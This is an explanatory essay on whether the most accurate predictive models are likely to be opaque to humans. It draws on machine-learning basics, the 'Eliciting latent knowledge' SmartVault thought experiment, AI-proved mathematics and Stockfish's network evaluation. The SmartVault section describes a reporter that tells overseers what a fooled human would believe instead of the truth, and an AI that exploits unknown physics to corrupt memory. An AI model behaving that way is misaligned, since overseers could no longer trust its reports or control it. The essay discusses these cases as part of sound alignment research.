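# Is the most predictive model likely to be one that no human understands?

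## The question and the terms needed to test it

A predictive model is a rule that takes some facts about a case and estimates another, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings or a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. For most of the history of science, people wrote such rules themselves and could explain them. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts the numbers inside a very large formula until the outputs match recorded data, and there may be nobody who can explain how the finished formula arrives at its answers. Some AI safety researchers suspect that the best models will usually be ones nobody can explain. If so, people who insist on understanding the models they rely on would have to accept worse predictions or spend much more to get equally good ones.

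A pendulum shows the difference between the two kinds of model. The time T of one full swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the strength of gravity. A person can see from this formula that a string four times as long doubles the time, and that the weight of the bob makes no difference, because it does not appear. The formula also has a known limit, because its derivation assumes narrow swings. When the pendulum swings 90 degrees to either side, the true time is about 18% longer than the formula gives. A neural network with five million fitted numbers, trained on recordings of both narrow and wide swings, might well predict the wide swings better. But a person could not tell from reading those numbers whether the weight of the bob matters.

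The network is an opaque model, which means people can check its predictions but cannot follow how it reaches them. The formula is a human-understood model, one whose parts and interactions people can state, follow and reason about.

### How training finds a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra introduces them in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* with the straight line y = ax + b, which might predict ice cream sales from temperature. The parameters are a and b, and each choice of values for them gives a different model. A neural network is a longer formula of the same kind. It multiplies its inputs by parameters (also called weights), adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. It then repeats these steps on the outputs. Cotra's toy network, with three inputs and two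 outputs, has ten weights. The largest networks in regular use in 2021, when Cotra wrote, had hundreds of billions.

Choosing among all the possible settings requires a measure of error. A common one is the squared error, which is the gap between prediction and truth multiplied by itself. Gradient descent is the usual way of making it small: a training procedure that repeatedly changes a model's parameters by small steps in the direction that most reduces its error. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for one step, which in words is

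new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error,

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises.

The smallest possible case is a model with a single weight, w, that predicts wx. Suppose the input x is 2, the correct answer is 6, and the weight starts at w = 1. The model predicts 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6), or −16 at w = 1. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2, and the squared error has fallen to 0.64. A second step raises w to 2.92 and lowers the squared error to about 0.026. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8 and raise the squared error to 31.36.

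This arithmetic is the same whether w stands for the strength of gravity or for something that has no name. That causes no difficulty with one weight, but when there are many, the slope for any one weight can also depend on the current values of all the others, as Stein and Raidl explain. For example, if the model predicts w₁w₂x, the distance that w₁ moves depends on the current value of w₂. Researchers can have the program, the data and a record of every step, and still be unable to say why the network came out as it did. Unrestricted training is training of this kind, for predictive accuracy alone, with no requirement that people be able to follow the resulting model.

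Low error on the training data proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorise the answers. A better measure of prediction is held-out error, a model's error on data that played no part in its training. Researchers usually split their data at random, train on one portion and test on the other. The two errors can differ greatly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise, then abruptly starts to predict unseen examples well. The network's internal complexity typically falls as this happens. Better prediction can therefore accompany a simpler model, although the simpler model may still be far too complicated for a person to read.

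Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that random splitting makes the test data resemble the training data, while the conditions in which people use the model may change. Image-recognition networks that did well on held-out pictures made mistakes on pictures with changes too small for a person to see. Prediction for conditions outside the range of the training data is called extrapolation, and a model with the lowest held-out error can still extrapolate worse than its rivals. A less readable model sometimes extrapolates better. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes a network trained on the responses of cells in the retina to white noise, which looks like the snow on an untuned television. The network then predicted fairly well how the cells respond to films of real scenes, which earlier, simpler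 models had failed to do.

### Grades of understanding

Philosophers of science have long separated prediction from understanding. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, on whose work Chirimuuta builds, argue that an oracle that predicted every observation perfectly would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions come about. By their criterion, scientists should be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone meets this criterion by seeing from the pendulum formula that a longer string means a slower swing. A feeling of understanding is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts Carl Hempel's warning that poor explanations can leave people quite satisfied, and de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

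There is less agreement about how much is missing when a model only predicts. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, two founders of machine learning, did not treat explanation as central, and argues that opacity interferes with only a narrow set of scientific goals. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), by contrast, argues that today's predictive models remain descriptive because they were not designed to discover the reusable variables and mechanisms on which scientific understanding depends. Some of this disagreement is about what "understanding" covers, so it helps to distinguish four grades of it.

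The most demanding kind of understanding is being able to state the whole model. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take in all of it at once. The pendulum formula meets this standard, as do small decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, and short equations found by computer search. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) treats such trees and equations as models that a person can inspect whole.

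A single prediction is easier to follow than the whole model. A decision tree fourteen questions deep can have more than 16,000 endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but tracing one case through it takes only fourteen answers.

Naming the concepts a model uses is a more limited kind of understanding, because people can say what a piece of the model stands for without being able to say how the pieces work together. In a medical decision tree, one branch might stand for patients with high blood pressure. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, language models contain internal representations, or "features", that work much as human concepts do. Names can mislead, though. In Lipton's example of a simple flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak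 immunity.

Finally, people may know only that a model predicts well, which can still be valuable. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method from its performance, much as people can trust a microscope without knowing its optics. They add that other methods must independently check the results. Without such checks, a good record is evidence of reliability only under the conditions in which the method was tested.

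A model's type does not determine how well people understand it. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Full access to a model does not guarantee understanding either. The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, quoted by Chirimuuta, note that researchers know every connection in an artificial network and its entire training history, yet still do not understand in any meaningful way how it works. A model counts as human-understood only if people can state its parts and follow how they interact, so naming some of its concepts is not enough.

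### Three claims that can come apart

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) that opaque models may outrun readable ones, and called this plausible, which is weaker than calling it likely. The argument contains three claims:

1. An opaque model predicts best.
2. Unrestricted training finds that model more cheaply than science finds an equally good one that people can read.
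3. Requiring readability therefore makes a system uncompetitive.

Here, a system is "competitive" if it needs only a little more computation than the unrestricted system to reach the same performance.

Evidence for claim 1 is easy to overrate. Suppose the five-million-number network beats the schoolbook pendulum formula on wide swings. Physicists have a longer formula that is accurate for wide swings and that they can also read, so the result would show only that the network beats the formula it was compared with. Researchers have also argued, most famously in work on medical and judicial risk scores, that when very many different models predict about equally well, one of them is probably readable.

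Claim 2 could be true even if claim 1 were false. For example, a readable model might match the network exactly but take ten times the computation and years of human work to find. Claim 1 could also be true for now and claim 2 false, if the network leads only because nobody has tried very hard to build a readable model.

Claim 3 follows from the other two only if we also assume that people cannot easily come to understand the network once they have it. If they can, developers could train without restriction, work out afterwards how the model reaches its predictions, and so satisfy the requirement with little extra work. This is understanding after training. Much also depends on the size of the interpretability cost, meaning the accuracy lost, or the extra computation needed, when a model must be understandable. A slightly less accurate model that people can understand may be good enough for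 a hospital but not for a developer racing against rivals.

One clear case is enough to show that the most predictive model can be opaque, but showing that it is likely to be opaque requires a pattern across fields. Preferably, some of those fields would be chosen for reasons other than that a neural network had already predicted best there.

### Four questions for each case

The useful evidence comes from fields in which people have built both models they understand and models they don't for the same task. Four questions help assess each case. Which model predicts better? On which data does it predict better, and do those data resemble the training data or extend beyond them? How much computation and human work did each model require? Can people understand the model that predicts better afterwards?

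Brain-machine interfaces, one of Chirimuuta's case studies, are a small test of the method. These devices record from electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in movement, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into the motion of a cursor or robotic arm. A decoder from 1986 treats each neuron as having a preferred direction and adds up those directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, a person can work out without a computer that the cursor will go down and slightly to the left. Researchers used this decoder for nearly three decades, although it rests on false assumptions about how neurons behave. In 2006 another group introduced a decoder based on the Kalman filter, which kept a linear relation between firing and movement and added a continually updated prediction of where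 the movement was heading. Later researchers trained a neural network to link recordings directly to intended movements, with no assumptions about what the neurons represent.

Users reached their targets faster with the network than with the best Kalman filter, and the network performed better when the neurons' responses varied from day to day. For this task, and among the decoders that people had tried, that is decent evidence for claim 1. It is much weaker evidence for claim 2, because the decoders it outperformed were linear, and the comparison does not show how hard it would have been to find a readable nonlinear decoder. The case even counts against claim 3. Human trials were using Kalman filters when Chirimuuta wrote in 2020, and one obstacle to using the networks was the heavy computation needed to run them in real time on a small portable device. There was then no method for recovering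 the function that a network of this size had learned, although researchers had made illuminating analyses of very small ones. Chirimuuta expected better tools to help, but thought the networks would remain harder to understand than earlier decoders.

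## The argument that gradient descent may outpace science

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* about how to make a trained model reveal facts that affect its predictions but are not visible in them. They compare gradient descent with science to explain why one promising solution to this problem might fail.

### The SmartVault

Their running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and more moving parts than any person could operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a learned predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the building might take, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted video people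 would approve of.

People don't have to follow the actions for this to work, because they judge only the outcome, based on what the camera shows. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the video looks as good as if the thief had failed. To predict that video reliably, the predictor has to account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore want to train an extra part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

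The simplest way to train a reporter is on cases so easy that people are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would get every easy case right. One translates the predictor's internal variables into human terms. The other answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly.

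One remedy is to let a human operate the vault and try to deceive other humans. The operator knows what really happened and can supply the right label. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an onlooker checks a few others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlooker now gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter could still pass by imitating a very thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans, such as some property of transistors that lets the AI corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

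The next proposal is to teach humans the missing physics by having AI assistants help them do science, which here includes every ordinary way of improving one's understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Christiano and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. If people could learn everything the predictor has learned, they could label the hard cases too, and a reporter that merely imitated less informed humans would fail in training.

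### The counterexample

Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their objection to this proposal "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent produced the predictor's knowledge by keeping whatever reduced the error on the training data. Humans, with or without AI assistants, change their picture of the world in ways they understand. There is no obvious reason why these two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort, and either might be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. An assistant able to teach people everything in the predictor could therefore plausibly take far more computation to train than the predictor did. With a normal amount of computation, people would learn only part of it, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed humans this produced without being detected.

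The three researchers offer an intuition based on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting the shape into which a protein folds. They find it very plausible that training a model to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a stronger, future AlphaFold. They also imagine a time when the best way to do biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good. This is a thought experiment about systems that did not exist in 2021, and the researchers put no figure on either cost. AlphaFold's accuracy doesn't settle which would cost more, because AlphaFold shows only what it costs to train a model that predicts.

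The extra computation matters because they want a competitive solution. They measure every proposal against what they call the unaligned benchmark, the system that developers would get by training for performance alone. A solution has to match its speed and performance and also answer questions honestly. Ideally, the extra computation for training would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. They set this strict standard for commercial and political reasons. If AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to use them despite the risk, and a safe alternative at ten times the price would not remove that incentive. The counterexample therefore holds even if humans could eventually learn what the predictor has learned, as long as they could not do so with only the computation the benchmark uses.

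### The claim as two curves

Christiano, Cotra and Xu put all this in words, but a little notation makes it easier to see what would count as evidence. Let c be an amount of computation. Let L_G(c) be the lowest held-out error that unrestricted training can reach with it, and L_S(c) the lowest held-out error of any human-understood model that science, with AI help, can reach with the same amount. Both fall as c rises. Science is competitive at budget c if

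L_S((1 + δ)c) ≤ L_G(c) + τ,

where δ is the small fraction of extra computation that developers would put up with and τ is the small loss of accuracy. The counterexample is a world in which this inequality fails at the budgets developers actually have. It can fail at all of them even if L_S and L_G approach the same value as c grows without limit.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let the errors be percentages, let the units of computation be arbitrary, and suppose that

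L_G(c) = 2 + 30/c^(1/2) and L_S(c) = 2 + 30/c^(1/4).

With unlimited computation both methods would reach an error of 2%, so there is no prediction that only an opaque model can make. At finite budgets they are far apart:

| Computation c | L_G(c) | L_S(c) | Computation science needs to match L_G(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.03% | 2.95% | 1,000,000,000,000 |

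At a budget of 10,000, another 10% of computation would lower the error of science only from 5% to about 4.93%. Science would need 10,000 times the computation to catch up with gradient descent at that budget. This multiple grows with the budget, although the gap in accuracy shrinks.

Other curves would make the problem much milder. If science always needed ten times as much computation, its error at a budget of 10,000 would be 2.95%, against 2.3% for unrestricted training. That still fails the competitiveness test, but many users would accept it. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether the penalty is a fixed multiple or a growing one, and the argument from 2021 gives no reason to expect one over the other.

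Which method predicts better may also depend on the budget. Science can already draw on centuries of results, so on a small budget a physicist with a textbook formula may well predict better than a network trained from scratch. Gradient descent is most likely to lead where existing theory is weak and data are plentiful.

The curves fit the SmartVault badly in one respect. L_G and L_S are averages over many cases, and two models with equal average error can be wrong about different things. The vault is in danger if the predictor has learned a single fact about cameras that people don't know, even if people predict better overall. On the other hand, the predictor could be far ahead on average because it is better at predicting reflections on the vault floor, and that would be harmless.

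### Using gradient descent to improve human beliefs

If gradient descent is so efficient, perhaps people can use it on their own beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu next consider a proposal based on this idea, called imitative generalization. They represent a person's picture of the world as a Bayes net, a diagram with probabilities attached whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. One variable might be where the diamond is, and another whether a robber is in the building.

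The procedure starts with all the changes people could make to their net. A model learns to predict how a person, helped by AI assistants, would make predictions after adopting each change. The system then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. In effect, this is training with human beliefs as the adjustable parameters. If it worked, people would get the best net that the benchmark's computation could find, and would no longer depend on what science could discover with it. The researchers describe imitative generalization as more speculative than AI-assisted science, but they again assume it works and look for a failure that remains.

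They find one in a model's ontology, the set of concepts it uses. The hope is that the search would add something about transistors to the human net and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such variables, or it keeps them but changes what they stand for, which is just as bad, and worse if people don't notice. A person who adopted this net could predict the video very well and still be unable to tell from it whether there was a diamond in the room.

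How likely such an ontology mismatch is depends on its form. In the textbook form, basic physics shifts, so that humans reason about solid objects while the AI reasons about atoms. Christiano and his colleagues think this is improbable. They add in a footnote that it would be an unusually good case for science outdoing gradient descent, because people could track how the new structures give rise to the old ones. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, and make predictions about society from principles of how ideas spread, without reference to what any individual believes. Their greatest worry by far is a messy mismatch, in which the model's variables don't match any concept a person would recognise. Their evidence was that researchers looking inside the large language models of the time could recognise some of the computations but not a great many others. This is evidence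 that the models were hard to interpret in 2021, but it does not show that they lacked human concepts, and the three researchers allowed that the concepts might be there but not yet found.

### Understanding a model that already exists

People in this position may still be able to understand the net. Science may have been unable to find it with the available resources, but people can study it directly once training has found it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the results into video. Human civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules of the simulation, but with the code and the video to compare it with, people might make sense of it in a few years. The right match between parts of the code and everyday objects might be obvious once someone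 found it.

This remark describes understanding a model after training, and it weakens the inference that readable models are uncompetitive because gradient descent takes fewer resources than science. The story about the aliens suggests that understanding a trained model may take far fewer resources than discovering it by science. But a few years could still be much too long for a developer with rivals, and the story doesn't compare those years with what training requires.

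The researchers did not find the remark reassuring enough. They wanted a description of how people would recognise a correct match between any given net and human concepts, in enough detail to train a reporter. They never expected people to spend years studying each new model. "Maybe humans would recognise it" lacks that detail, and they write that it leaves them more or less back where they began. They also write that study after training would be hardest when a familiar concept corresponds to a function of the model's internal variables so complicated that describing the correspondence takes longer than describing the model. A reporter or a researcher could then make up a structure that looks right, and it would be difficult to distinguish from the correct one.

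### How much Christiano, Cotra and Xu claim

The counterexample, that gradient descent is more efficient than science, comes from a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method fails. Unless the builder can show that this world is inconsistent, the method is rejected, however improbable the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu chose these rules because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could break down quickly once AI surpasses humans, leaving little time to invent new ones. The rules suit that purpose, but they require the breaker's counterexample only to be coherent.

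In footnote 35 they say that the claim looks plausible, at least on the surface, but that a builder might still give a good argument that groups of humans doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They did not see how such an argument would go. In footnote 36 they consider counting gradient descent as part of science, so that people would replace their old understanding of some phenomenon with a trained network. This idea leads to imitative generalization and its difficulties.

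Footnote 41 is the most relevant part for judging what is likely. It describes the hope that gradient descent is needed only for narrow models, such as one of how transistors behave, while people still work out the larger picture of how things fit together. The three researchers set this hope aside because it raises subtle questions about how people would combine narrow models and how narrow a model must be to be safe, and because they wanted a method that works even when the AI's whole view of the world is incomprehensible. They don't argue that the hope is false. Much current science seems to fit it, since a biologist who uses a network to predict a protein's shape still decides what to do with that shape for reasons other biologists can follow.

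### Was inscrutability inevitable?

Alignment researchers have since argued, mainly on the forum LessWrong, about whether AI could ever have been built in a more readable way. Those who think it couldn't usually start from the complexity of the world. A generally capable system needs an enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black except when they are muddy. Programmers could write all these facts in by hand, but the program would be too long for anyone to grasp. The system could instead learn them using a short, clear algorithm, but the algorithms that train today's networks are already fairly simple, and that has not made the networks readable. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, suspects that even a short and elegant algorithm for intelligence would go on learning and modifying itself until it looked like noise. Similarly, a perfectly compressed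 file looks random because any pattern left in it would allow further compression.

Wyeth also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg, who measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. This is probably the most rigorous argument for inevitability, but something complex in Legg's sense can still be easy to understand. No short program will print a telephone directory, yet anyone can read one. The theorem implies that no person could hold a very capable predictor in mind all at once. It leaves open whether people could follow individual predictions or understand how the parts work together, which depends on how the complexity is organised.

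Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that older kinds of model, such as logical and probabilistic ones, look readable mostly because people put helpful labels on them. In one well-known diagram, arrows run from the season to rain and to a lawn sprinkler, from both of these to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. Replacing the words with random strings doesn't change the calculations, but a reader can then learn very little from the diagram. To understand it, they would have to work out what each variable corresponds to in the world, which is also the task with a neural network. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes agreed but thought the title too strong. He argued that a probabilistic model that needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a job really is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000,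 though nobody will understand either if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion.

The best counterargument is that successful interpretability research would show that opacity was unnecessary. If researchers worked out how a large trained network reaches its predictions, they would have a readable account of the same computation. A readable model with the same accuracy would therefore exist, and it would have been reasonable to look for one from the start. Some people go further and argue that designers with a good theory should need fewer steps than gradient descent, because gradient descent doesn't use any understanding of the subject.

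The first part of this argument is right that if interpretation succeeds completely, an opaque model is not the only one that can predict best. But that proves little about how hard it is to find the readable version without the network. People can rewrite any network of the simple kind that turns negative sums into zero as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, but the tree may be astronomically large, and the usual methods for growing decision trees from data might never find it. So a readable equivalent can exist even when the only practical way to find it is to train the opaque model first and then interpret it. As for designers with a good theory, in many fields nobody has the theory yet, and developing it is part of the work.

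Another reply draws on software security. Programmers who need to prove that software is safe restrict how they write it from the start, because proving much about an arbitrary finished program can be extremely hard. In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box*, Bryon Aragam says similarly that even the biggest neural networks can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". Recent experiments with language models built to be readable have begun to measure what must be given up to do this.

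Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, concedes that the fastest way to more powerful systems will probably not reveal much about how they work. But he expects that anyone who did examine a system in detail would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks, and that untangling it would make the system more accurate and faster. So far this is a forecast, which is how he presents it. The prospect alarms him because safety research would then also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If he is right, the most predictive model would be one that people had understood well enough to clean up, and today's opaque models lead only because nobody has done that yet.

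### AI that does science

In 2021 all of this rested on guesses about the resources automated science would need. There is now some evidence, most of it from mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a set of short conditions. The model found an algorithm whose time, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than any exponential in n. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI verified it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

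The hypothesis dated from 1999, so experts had gone 27 years without finding such an algorithm. Now they have one and, much like the people in the story about the aliens, have to work out how to understand it. It is unclear how quickly they can, but they can build on the result before they understand it. Six days after the announcement, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) opened a post about the hypothesis and related problems on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, by assuming that the recent AI proofs were correct.

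Understanding an AI proof can take longer than checking it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof about games in which the players share quantum entanglement. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of such a game at once falls at a certain rate, but left open whether it falls much faster. The AI proof shows that it does, and builds on Yuen's earlier paper. Yuen was probably as well placed as anyone to understand the proof quickly, and presumed it was correct because of the Lean version, but still expected to need some time to digest it.

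The volume of new results adds to the difficulty. OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October alone, Enter.co reports, and when the 3-SAT algorithm appeared, Aaronson wrote that researchers were still struggling to digest the earlier results. OpenAI arranged for outside experts, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and explain the proof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Lean can verify a proof, but explaining it still takes people, who now seem to be the scarcer resource. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* mentions a small sign of the difference between the two tasks: the version that Lean checked gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the written paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis.

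The costs vary widely. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost of each of ten earlier proofs at under $2,000 at the going price for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but that there was no word on how many other problems had used up the same sum without being solved. At the high end is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in three dimensions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that they can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours* gives the scale of the work, which amounts to about a hundred years of agent time if all the agents worked throughout. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model, which the 2021 argument does include. However,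 the training cost of a general-purpose model can be spread over many projects, and the SmartVault argument made no allowance for this.

So automated science takes far fewer resources than a reader in 2021 might have supposed, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is close to the best possible case, because people devised proofs to be checked, and each step must follow from earlier ones by accepted rules. A system that looks for proofs therefore searches only among objects that people can read, at least line by line. Gradient descent on a predictive model isn't restricted to readable results, which may be one reason it works so well. Predictive models also have no equivalent of Lean. People can test a model on more data, but no finite number of tests guarantees that its next prediction will be right.

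Simplifying a proof also differs from simplifying a predictive model. A short proof establishes a theorem as well as a long one, so mathematicians lose nothing when they simplify. Simplifying a predictive model usually means discarding some of the weak regularities that made it accurate, and there may be no short version that predicts as well. The Navier–Stokes result shows how much proving theorems can differ from making predictions. The equations are a model of fluids that humans understand. People can learn something about the equations from a proof that they can break down, but the proof does not make any forecast more accurate and, as TechSpot notes, it is not a prediction that real water or air will do anything strange.

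*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something closer to empirical science. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model and modelling human preferences. The AI system being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a processor used for AI training. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of processor time, and the final score comes from test data that the system never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the standard.

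The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading systems has doubled about every three months. On any reasonable reading, these large gains lower L_S. In the invented example above, 2.3 times the computation would reduce science's error at a budget of 10,000 from 5% to about 4.4%. Unrestricted training reaches 2.3%, so most of the gap would remain. Three more years of doubling at the same pace would close it if nothing else changed.

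There are reasons not to extend the trend so far. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and many experiments in biology or medicine offer neither. Their efficiency figure reflects how soon a system reaches a score that an expert also reached. The quality of the final result is the better guide to how low an error automated science can reach, and it has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Better experiments would also lower L_G, because most of the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn describe involve improving a trained network or its training data. A system can also earn a top score without any person understanding more than before.

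## Chess: a hand-written evaluation replaced by a trained network

Chess offers a more direct comparison. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the world's strongest chess players, began using a trained network to evaluate positions, a job previously done by a formula that people had written. The network fitted into the same program, and the developers routinely test changes by having versions of Stockfish play thousands of games against each other, so there is a precise record of how much difference it made.

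### What an evaluation function predicts

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It can rarely follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and estimates which side has the better position. The rule for making this estimate, called the evaluation function, turns a position into a single number. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe this number as an approximation of how the game would end if both sides played correctly. Programmers often express it in pawns, so that +1 means an advantage worth one pawn.

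Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions that the evaluation function rates +0.2 and +1.5 for White. After the second, Black can choose between positions rated +0.6 and +0.8. Black will pick whichever is worse for White, so the first move is worth +0.2 and the second +0.6, and the program plays the second. But if the position rated +0.6 is really worth −1, the program has blundered even though it searched correctly. A more accurate evaluation function gives better moves from the same search, but if it is also slower, the program examines fewer positions in the same time.

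### The formula and the network

Stockfish's old evaluation added up 13 terms, most of which a club player would recognise. Material was the total value of the pieces, adjusted for where they stood. Mobility depended on how many safe squares each piece could move to, and king safety depended on the threats against the king. Other terms included a bonus for having both bishops and a penalty for an isolated pawn. The program calculated each term once for the middle of the game and once for the endgame, then blended the two according to how much material was left.

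People could understand the hand-written evaluation, though nobody could hold all of it in mind. It took up about a quarter of the program's code, and the developers had tuned it in test games as well as by reasoning about chess. When it rated a position at +1.3, a person could go through the terms and see what made up the 1.3. The program's moves were still not easy to explain, because each one depended on the evaluations of a huge number of positions.

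The replacement is a small network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The original Stockfish version worked from basic facts about the position, such as which piece stands on which square, with no terms for mobility or king safety. The network has only a few layers, and its design takes advantage of how little a typical move changes the board. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square from the first layer's sums and adds those for the new one, which is much faster than recalculating the sums from scratch. The early networks still cut the search speed roughly in half, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, but the program became stronger anyway.

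### What the change was worth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 0.64.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* (2020) gives the results of two tests. In the first, the version with the network played 60,000 fast games against the version with the formula. It won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Its average score was 0.630 per game, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 Elo points, with a margin of error of 2.1. The second test used twice the thinking time and eight processor threads instead of one, and the network version led by 89.5 points over 40,000 games.

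Other published figures are larger. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers puts the first release with the network about 130 Elo points ahead of its predecessor. But according to Stockfish's release notes, part of that gain came from retuning the whole engine, so about 90 points is the better estimate for the evaluation alone.

The formula stayed in the program for another three years. Soon after introducing the network, the developers limited it to positions where material was fairly even, and kept the faster formula for lopsided ones. By August 2023 the formula handled only positions that were nearly decided. In *Remove classical evaluation*, the message that accompanied the deletion, Stockfish's developers called the formula "probably the best of its class" but no longer worth maintaining. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by 1.7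 to 2.4 points. The formula was by then about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation.

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Network against formula, August 2020 | about 90 | 0.63 |
| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | about 130 | 0.68 |
| Network against formula, August 2023 | about 250 | 0.81 |
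| Keeping the formula for decided positions against deleting it | about 2 | 0.503 |

### How fair the comparison is

The tests from August 2020 were unusually well controlled. Both sides used the same search program and had the same amount of time, and there were enough games to make chance unimportant. The network was slower, so it won while examining fewer positions. The improvement in its individual predictions was therefore probably larger than the 90-point margin suggests.

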